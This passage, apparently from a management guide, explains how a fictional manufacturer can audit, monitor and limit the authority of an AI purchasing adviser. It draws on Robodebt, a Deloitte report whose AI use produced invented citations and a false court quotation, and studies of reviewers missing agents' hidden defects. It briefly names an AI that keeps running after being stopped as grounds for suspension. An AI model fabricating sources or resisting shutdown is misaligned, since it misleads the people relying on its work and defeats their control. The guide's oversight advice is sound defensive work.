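| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using the AI was statistically significant. Their apparent lasting gain, to 36.3% afterwards, mostly disappeared once the researchers took account of which doctor had performed each examination. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and those three had found polyps least often at the start.

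The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The studies also counted different growths, and the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who may therefore never have come to depend on it. There is even some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later examinations, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

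Tarnbrook should test whether its buyers lose their skills over time. It can measure how well they do without the AI now, while they still remember how to work that way, and repeat the measurement each year.

### The same mistake in many companies

A company that doubts its own decisions often compares itself with its competitors. This works badly if they all take advice from the same model. Suppose five refrigerator makers each have a 20% chance of overestimating demand. If their errors are independent, all five will overestimate it about one time in 3,000. If they all use the same forecast, all five will overestimate it 20% of the time, and when they do, each company's results will look normal for the industry.

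Advice can also be right for one company but wrong when several follow it. If demand in the region will support one more plant, a model could reasonably advise any one of the five makers to build. If all five ask and follow that advice, four of the plants will be surplus, and no company will be able to see this from its own file.

Evidence on how often this happens is indirect. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that even different models often make the same mistakes, but companies add their own data, questions and judgment, which probably makes their decisions less alike. Tarnbrook can't see its competitors' advice, but it can ask its supplier how many refrigerator makers use the same system. It can also ask someone who knows the market what would happen if competitors received the same advice.

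### The random audit

The most reliable way to find unnoticed errors is to examine decisions that nobody suspects. An audit sample is a set of decisions that someone draws at random for full expert re-analysis, whether or not anyone has suspected a fault. Tarnbrook could run its audit like this:

1. The quality manager lists every recommendation that passed review, which is 1,777 in the first year. Those that the buyers flagged don't belong on the list, because experts have already re-analysed them.
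2. Software draws 25 a month at random, or 300 over the year, after the buyers have finished with them. Neither the buyers nor the AI's supplier can predict which ones it will pick.
3. She assembles what was known on the day of each decision, using the decision record and dated documents. She removes the result, to prevent outcome bias.
4. An expert who took no part in the purchase works out what to order before seeing the AI's recommendation, then judges whether the recommendation was sound.
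5. A second expert re-analyses every recommendation that the first one rejected, and some that the first one accepted. The quality manager also slips in a few planted errors to see how many the experts miss.
6. She records the cause and cost of each confirmed fault, and calculates the rate for all the recommendations that passed.
7. She searches the other recommendations for the same cause. If one was unsound because the AI had used an expired price list, she can look for every order that relied on that list.

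Suppose the experts find 6 unsound recommendations among the 300. That is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. All 1,777 would then include about 36 unsound recommendations, and probably between 16 and 76.

The audit's estimate is close to the 38 missed errors that Tarnbrook estimated from its planted errors. The close match is partly luck, because both intervals are wide, but the two methods rely on different assumptions. The estimate from planted errors depends on those errors being as easy to catch as real ones, while the audit depends on the experts being right. If the audit had found 20 unsound recommendations instead of 6, its estimate would have been about 118, and Tarnbrook would have had good reason to think that its planted errors were easier to catch than real ones.

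Mistakes by the experts matter a great deal when faults are rare. If the experts wrongly reject 1% of sound recommendations, that is about three of the 300, which could be half of the six rejections. Each rejection therefore needs a second opinion.

At three hours each, 300 re-analyses would take 900 hours, more than the buyers spend on the entire review. Auditing 100 would take 300 hours, but if two were unsound, the interval would be 0.6% to 7%, or about 10 to 124 recommendations. Tarnbrook could start with 100 and continue if the number of unsound recommendations at the upper end of that range would be too expensive to ignore.

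An audit of this size provides little evidence about rare disasters. Even if none of the 300 recommendations would have caused one, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, or about 18 disasters among the 1,777. At that rate, a sample of 300 would include none about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited recommendations without a disaster, which is more than Tarnbrook receives in a year. Tarnbrook should therefore fully check every order large enough to threaten the company, and use the random audit for the rest.

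### Other ways to find hidden failures

Tarnbrook can use cheaper methods between audits, and some of them also cover decisions that it makes too rarely to sample:

| Method | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor drift, meaning gradual change in the AI's inputs or in how often buyers override it | New suppliers rise from 10% to 30% of orders. | A fault that has been there since the first day |
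| Collect complaints and near misses | The production line keeps running only because a neighbouring factory lends Tarnbrook some steel. | Losses that nobody feels, such as overpaying a supplier, who won't complain |
| Make some decisions without the AI | Buyers handle ten randomly chosen orders a month on their own. | Mistakes that the buyers and the AI share |
| Bring in outside reviewers | A market specialist examines the demand model for the plant. | Anything that Tarnbrook doesn't show them |

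A change in the override rate can have several causes. Suppose the buyers override the AI on 20 of 167 orders in January and on 7 of 167 in June. The fall from 12% to 4% is larger than chance would usually produce. The AI may have improved, the orders may have become easier, or the buyers may have stopped reading the recommendations. The share of planted errors that the buyers catch would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should fall only if the buyers are paying less attention.

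Monitoring the data isn't enough if the rules around the AI change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF* examines an automated system used in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework to enforce job seekers' obligations. Nobody updated the system when the law changed. The data about job seekers could have looked the same as before while decisions to cancel their payments became unlawful. Tarnbrook should list the laws, contracts and prices that its AI relies on, and assign someone to check them for changes.

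Handling some orders alone maintains buyers' skills and provides an independent comparison. With 120 such orders a year, the success rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it is only a rough measure of performance. But buyers can also discover things that the AI's recommendations leave out, such as a local supplier.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded repayment from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It used a fixed rule rather than anything like a modern AI model, but it shows how an automated system can keep producing bad decisions for years after people have noticed the fault.

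The scheme compared the income people reported each fortnight with their employers' tax records. If someone didn't explain a difference, the scheme spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the record covered. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the next six. If the employer's record covered the whole year, averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would appear to have claimed benefits while working, and would receive a demand for repayment.

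A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme. Its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes a long series of warnings:

| When | Who raised the problem | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers inside the Department of Social Services | Officials prepared a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and claimed that no new law was necessary. |
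| December 2016 to January 2017 | Welfare recipients, journalists and the Australian Council of Social Service | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics. |
| From 2017 | Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals | The Department of Human Services corrected individual cases but kept using averaging. |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Nobody finalised its draft advice or acted on it. |
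| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The government stopped basing debts on averaging alone in November. |

The practice ended about five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry. The government then repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

Several of the usual causes hid the fault or made it easier to ignore. The government judged the scheme by its expected savings, and money from people who paid debts they didn't owe would have counted towards those savings. The system also treated a lack of response as confirmation. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, yet the department launched the full scheme in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, 76% of the people the scheme had processed had debts based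 on averaging.

Outside review failed because the reviewer relied on the people under review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information. This was the wrong test because that information was the averaged income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal.

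The tribunal's rulings didn't reach the right people either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she never read a 2017 ruling that the debts had no legal force. The department also avoided publicity by not appealing, since an appeal would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times explains.

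A random audit during the 2015 pilots would have been the best way to detect the problem. The department could have drawn 100 debts, obtained payslips from employers and recalculated each person's income by fortnight. Before Robodebt, its staff had manually reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, so it already knew how to do this. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, the audit would have found about ten wrong debts. Monitoring for drift would have missed the problem, because the rule was wrong from the start.

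But the officials who hid legal advice might have hidden an audit too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommends better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials. At Tarnbrook, the quality manager should report audit results directly to the board rather than to a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on the AI's savings.

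### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that the Ombudsman later reported on. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the report went online on 14 August, according to a department statement in Region.

Eight days later, a journalist wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations after hearing from an academic who specialises in welfare. According to the correspondence, which the department released under freedom of information law, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also cited a journal article that nobody could find, and gave another article the wrong title. Fortune (2025) identifies Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, as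 the person who alerted the media, and reports that the errors included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The department had allowed Deloitte to use AI to analyse computer code. But Deloitte had also used AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and it acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. The case was Amato, in which the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause, and asked for A$97,587 back.

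An outside reader noticed the problem about seven weeks after the report's date. This was fast compared with Robodebt, but it depended on a specialist happening to read the footnotes. In a similar case, Fortune (2025) wrote in November about Deloitte's May report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Complaints from people affected by such a report would probably not expose false footnotes, and monitoring for drift doesn't apply to a single document.

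Checking the references before payment would have revealed that some were false. If one reference in ten was false, looking up 30 at random would have given a 96% chance of finding at least one false reference. Even looking up every reference would have cost very little compared with the price of the report. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepts that it did not follow appropriate review and oversight processes.

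Looking up a reference shows whether it exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. The article with the wrong title was real, but according to the journalist's email, Deloitte had used it to support a point about software design, while it argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte maintained that correcting the errors didn't change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a sound analysis can have bad footnotes, but checking the references couldn't show whether it was. To find out, the department would have needed an independent expert to re-analyse part of the system that Deloitte had reviewed. The references took more than one attempt to fix. Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September 2025 after what it called a comprehensive independent review, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted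 Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records further corrections on 3 February 2026.

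## Setting how much authority the advice gets

Tarnbrook now has an error rate, a catch rate and audit results, and it can use them to settle who decides what. It could give the AI any of four levels of authority, and choose a different level for each kind of decision:

| Level | Who decides | Tarnbrook example |
|---|---|---|
| AI informs | People decide. The AI supplies facts and forecasts, but no recommendation. | The second plant |
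| AI recommends, with review | A person approves or rejects each recommendation. | Large orders and new suppliers |
| AI acts, with sampled audit | The AI places the order, and experts later re-analyse a random sample. | Cheap parts from regular suppliers |
| AI is not used | People decide without it. | How much debt the owners will accept |

If buyers approve orders without reading them, the company moves from the second level to the third without choosing to. It may then skip the audits because it believes somebody has reviewed the orders.

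### Ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determines the answer. Risk is high when a wrong answer would do serious harm, especially harm that is hard to reverse.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, and have a person watch for patterns. | Consequential: set limits in advance, automate within them, and have people handle exceptions. |
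| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI and choose what to keep. | Strategic: executives define the question and decide, with analysis from AI. |

The briefing's main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that had more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. Its agents can upgrade a customer's plan without asking a person. But its leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that rule to decide which customer decisions to automate. People still decide how to balance supply and demand on the network, because that means trading reliability against cost.

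The customer-service example suggests that, contrary to intuition, some high-stakes decisions don't need a person's approval. When the right answer is clear, a company can often write it into a limit that software enforces, which avoids the mistakes reviewers make when they are tired. For example, Tarnbrook could block any order whose price differs from the supplier's signed quote.

The framework draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and MIT CISR didn't compare those companies with others that divided decisions differently. The framework also leaves the manager to judge how ambiguous a decision is. Tarnbrook could measure ambiguity by having two experts separately analyse 30 orders of the same kind. If they choose differently on 12 of them, the decision isn't routine, however small the orders are.

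### What review is worth

Review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. The average saving per recommendation is

p × d × L,

where p is the error rate, d is the catch rate, and L is the loss from acting on an unsound recommendation. Tarnbrook's planted-error test led to estimates of 3.4% for p and 44% for d. Each review takes 24 minutes, or $60 if a buyer's time costs $150 an hour. Buyers also flag about a tenth of sound recommendations, and at $200 to resolve each false alarm, this adds about $20 per recommendation.

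| Per recommendation | Unsound order loses $20,000 | Unsound order loses $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $299 | $30 |
| Reviewing time | $60 | $60 |
| False alarms | $20 | $20 |
| Net value of review | $219 | −$50 |

Review breaks even when an unsound order loses about $5,300.

The estimated saving is more reliable than the catch rate, which could easily be 31% or 58%, because the saving depends on p times d. That product is the share of recommendations that buyers correctly flagged, and Tarnbrook counted those directly, finding 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%. Tarnbrook does need the catch rate to estimate how many errors review misses. At $20,000 each, the missed errors cost about $381 per recommendation, which is more than review saves. Doubling the reviewing time would cost another $60 and would pay for itself if it raised the catch rate by about 9 percentage points, as long as false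 alarms didn't rise too.

The calculation assumes that flagging an error prevents the loss. In the planted-error test, buyers approved some of the orders they had flagged, so review stopped only 32% of the errors. If they did the same with real orders, the break-even loss would rise to about $7,400. The calculation also assumes that an expert decides what to do with each flagged order. If buyers instead replaced every flagged order with their own choice, they could easily do more harm than good.

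Suppose an error could cost $20,000 on each of 400 of Tarnbrook's 2,000 orders and $2,000 on each of the other 1,600, and that errors are equally common and equally likely to be caught in both groups. Reviewing every order would gain about $8,000 a year after costs, while reviewing only the 400 with the larger potential loss would gain about $88,000. Reviewing only those 400 would also free 640 of the buyers' 800 hours, some of which they could spend reviewing the same orders more closely.

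If Tarnbrook lets the AI place the other 1,600 orders, it still has to audit some of them. Re-analysing 100 orders at three hours each would cost $45,000 at the same hourly rate, more than half of the $80,000 saved by not reviewing the 1,600. Tarnbrook would also accept about 54 unsound orders a year, about 24 of which review would have caught.

### Losses that would ruin the company

An average is a poor guide when one loss could end the company. Suppose one order in 400,000 would lead to an accident that costs $60 million and bankrupts Tarnbrook. The expected loss is $150 per order. A review that catches 44% of these accident-causing orders would save an average of $66 per order reviewed. That is less than the review's $80 cost, so Tarnbrook would skip it if it followed the formula.

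Skipping the buyers' review would save Tarnbrook about $28,000 a year. But over ten years and 20,000 orders, it would raise the company's chance of going bankrupt from 3% to about 5%. Few owners would accept the extra risk for that money, and many would find even 3% too high, because a company can make up for many small losses with later gains but can't do so after going bankrupt.

Tarnbrook also couldn't know that the figure was one in 400,000. An audit of 300 orders could find no disasters even if the true rate were thousands of times higher. And the share of wrong prices that buyers catch wouldn't show whether they would notice a part that could cause a fire.

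Tarnbrook should therefore set a separate rule based on the largest possible loss, however unlikely it seems. For example, an engineer and a buyer could each do a full analysis of any order that could cost more than $2 million, and the software could block the order until both were done. Small orders also need a combined limit, such as a cap on what the AI can spend in a week, because one expired price list could affect hundreds of them before anyone looked.

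### Where human decision points help

People can also step in at a few points during the work instead of reviewing only the finished recommendation. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this on AI agents that did economic research, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In one version, the AI did everything. In the other, fixed code handled the data and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and the final paper. Three experts who didn't know which version they were judging found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs without these controls and 16 of 100 with them.

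The human decision points, or gates, can't take all the credit, because the fixed code changed at the same time. A smaller experiment separated the two, with 20 runs in each group:

| Share of runs that failed | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Runs with gates had fewer failures in both rows, but the groups are so small that the differences could be due to chance. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them, which is still not conclusive.

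The scoring also favoured the gates, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when a person refused to approve a flawed paper. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad work from being published, but it means the fall from 72% to 16% overstates how much the AI's work improved. With the controls, 35 of 100 runs still failed the test for a credible method, compared with 69 without them. The researchers also didn't measure how long people spent at the gates or report how often they stopped sound work, so nobody can calculate the value of these reviews as Tarnbrook did for its own.

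The most useful idea for Tarnbrook is the timing of approval. People approved the question and method before they saw the results, so they couldn't judge a method by whether they liked its answer. For the plant, the board could first approve the options, then the demand model and its main assumptions, and only then see which option ranks first. Otherwise, a director who already knows that 6% growth favours building may find 6% more reasonable than it is.

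Gates may help most when the material is unfamiliar to the AI. Failures fell most, from 88% to 16%, on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which the AI had probably seen little of in training. On a widely used survey of older Chinese adults, failures fell from 64% to 20%. The study's mathematical model implies that some steps need no gate, particularly when the AI generates few alternatives and general supervision works better than a checkpoint.

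### Testing whether decision-makers understand the case

An approval gate does little if the person at it doesn't understand what they are approving. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that people deciding whether to deploy advanced AI should have to demonstrate their understanding. A polished safety document used to show that its writers understood the system, but it no longer does, because AI can now produce such documents.

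Under their proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" and giving evidence. The statement covers the justification, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. A director could understand everything about the plant and still fail the last part by never asking whether Tarnbrook should raise its prices instead.

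For each of these subjects, the decision-maker has to show five abilities. A Tarnbrook director's test might look like this:

| Ability | Task |
|---|---|
| Explain | Without notes or AI help, tell a colleague why building is better than leasing. |
| Reason | Trace the 70% forecast back to the evidence for it. |
| Predict | Say how the forecast would change if orders grew by 3% a year instead of 6%. |
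| Challenge | Find the flaw in a persuasive AI-written argument for the plant. |
| Revise | Say what would have to change to make the plant worthwhile without the largest customer. |

Nobody on a board can understand everything, so the proposal allows "warranted deference". A director may rely on someone else's understanding of part of the case if they know what that part contributes and can say why they trust the person. The director also lists what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. How the builder calculates the weight of the roof may not matter, but where the growth rate comes from does, so a director who doesn't know has to learn it, find someone trustworthy who knows, or refuse to decide.

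Barrett and colleagues spent 12 weeks trying the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The work changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more safeguards and evidence. While writing the statements, team members also found gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. But nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions.

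Prediction would be the easiest ability to score. The quality manager could change an input, ask each director which way the forecast will move and by roughly how much, and then rerun the model. A director who gets most of these right understands the model, but its forecasts about refrigerators may still be inaccurate.

### What the law expects

Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, lets directors rely on reports from officers, employees and outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent. A law firm argues in a summary on Mondaq that this protection assumes human expertise, so directors should rely on the people who checked an AI's analysis and remain accountable for it, not on the AI's output. This is a lawyer's reading rather than a court ruling, but it fits the idea of warranted deference. If Tarnbrook's board wants to rely on the demand model,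 a qualified person should examine it and vouch for the conclusion.

Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. Courts generally won't second-guess an informed decision that turns out badly, but they have held directors liable for uninformed ones. The decision record would help show that the directors had informed themselves, but it also states that nobody had checked the demand model, which would count against them if they then did nothing about it.

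Boards have a separate duty to oversee the company, which Delaware lawyers call the *Caremark* duty after the case that established it. According to another article on Mondaq, liability requires a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. A board that receives regular audit results on its AI should easily avoid such a failure, though the article warns that there is no agreed minimum for AI oversight.

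Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan or a job interview, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Tarnbrook's purchasing system is unlikely to count as high-risk. For a lender that must comply, a measured catch rate would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate, because people who have been warned about AI's mistakes still miss them.

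American bank regulators have the longest experience with rules for models, but their main guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. That guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April. It isn't binding and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the same guidance from the regulator of national banks, adds that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

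On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners reviewing generative AI and agents. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework creates no new requirements, but it covers human approval of consequential decisions, procedures for suspending the AI, and records for reconstructing its actions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators had already been asking banks whether people remain involved in key decisions and how to shut autonomous systems down.

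Tarnbrook could borrow the idea of "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve applies to banks. It means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them, and the standing to get them fixed. Tarnbrook's quality manager has the independence, but she would need the board's backing to overrule a purchasing manager who wants the AI to do more.

### The dispute over human sign-off

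Some laws and company policies require a person to approve every important AI-assisted decision. One argument for this is accountability. If a named person must approve a loan refusal, that person has to answer for it and has a reason to object to a bad one. Another is contestability, meaning that people affected by a decision can challenge it. An applicant whose record has been mixed up with someone else's needs to reach a person who can listen to her and change the result. In Robodebt, an automated process treated people's silence as agreement and left them to disprove its claims.

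Ben Green made the best-known case against such requirements in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, so requiring a signature makes a flawed system look safe without correcting it and lets the agency and the developer shift blame to the employee who signed. Green wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

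Newer evidence supports his doubts about reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 70.1% of the software practitioners it surveyed said they paid close attention when an agent asked for permission to act, while 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. Given the first study's results, even those who pay close attention may miss problems.

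Both studies concern software, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real workplaces. Tarnbrook's buyers did catch 44% of the planted errors. Where the possible loss is $20,000, their review is well worth paying for, but it would be a mistake to tell the board that a person checks everything.

Green seems right that a signature shouldn't count as a safeguard until someone has measured which errors the signer catches. But this doesn't defeat the argument from contestability. Unlike a routine approver, the person who hears an appeal has one case instead of forty, and the applicant can supply facts that the AI never had. Appeals don't replace audits, though, since many people never appeal.

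Accountability doesn't require a signature on every item either. One NZ won't deploy an AI agent without a named business owner who answers for its results. That person can change the system or turn it off, but a buyer with 24 minutes per order can't. Tarnbrook could make the head of purchasing answerable for all 1,600 cheap orders, and ask for individual approval only where review catches enough errors to justify the time and effort or where the law requires it.

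### Widening, narrowing and withdrawing authority

Tarnbrook should write down, before seeing the results, what would change the AI's authority. Otherwise, a manager who likes the system will find reasons to excuse a bad month.

Before letting the AI place cheap orders itself, Tarnbrook needs a maximum acceptable error rate. If an unsound order loses $2,000, review is worth its cost only when more than about 9% of recommendations are unsound (80 ÷ (0.44 × 2,000)). Experts could re-analyse 100 of the AI's recommendations for cheap parts, drawn at random and including any that buyers flagged. If at most four are unsound, Tarnbrook can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 9%.

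*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses expert evaluations to test rules for which AI answers an organisation should release and which it should send to a person. The aim is to automate as much as possible while limiting errors among the released answers. The more rules Tarnbrook tests, the more likely it is that an unsuitable one passes by luck. If it tried ten unsuitable categories of order, each with a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. It should choose the category before testing or set a stricter standard for each.

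Even if the AI passes, it could start with a tenth of the orders for a month, much as One NZ first introduces its agents to small groups of customers. Tarnbrook should be able to cancel or return those orders.

Tarnbrook should require less evidence to narrow the AI's authority than to widen it, because going back to review for a few weeks does little harm. Suppose experts audit eight of the AI's orders each month, and Tarnbrook brings back review if at least two are unsound. At the current error rate of 3.4%, this would happen by chance about once every three years. If the rate rose to 15%, it would take about three months on average. That is slow, so Tarnbrook should also act on complaints and on sudden changes in prices or suppliers.

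The organisation should suspend the AI at once, before investigating, if, for example, it exceeds its spending limit, places an order that nobody can reconstruct, or keeps running after someone has tried to stop it. The organisation should also suspend any orders that depend on a law or major contract that has changed. Buyers need to be able to take over the same day, which is another reason for them to keep handling some orders without the AI.

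When the supplier replaces the model, the new version should go back to making recommendations with review. Tarnbrook can run both versions on the same 200 recent orders and have experts re-analyse only the orders on which the versions differ. If there are 20 of these, the work takes about 60 hours, compared with 600 for all 200. If the new version does at least as well as the old one, Tarnbrook can restore its authority in stages. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, Tarnbrook has to repeat the audit of 100.

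A new use needs its own test too, even if the model hasn't changed. The Federal Reserve warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommends that banks do further analysis first. A year of good steel orders would justify letting the AI buy more steel, but not letting it decide whether to build the plant.
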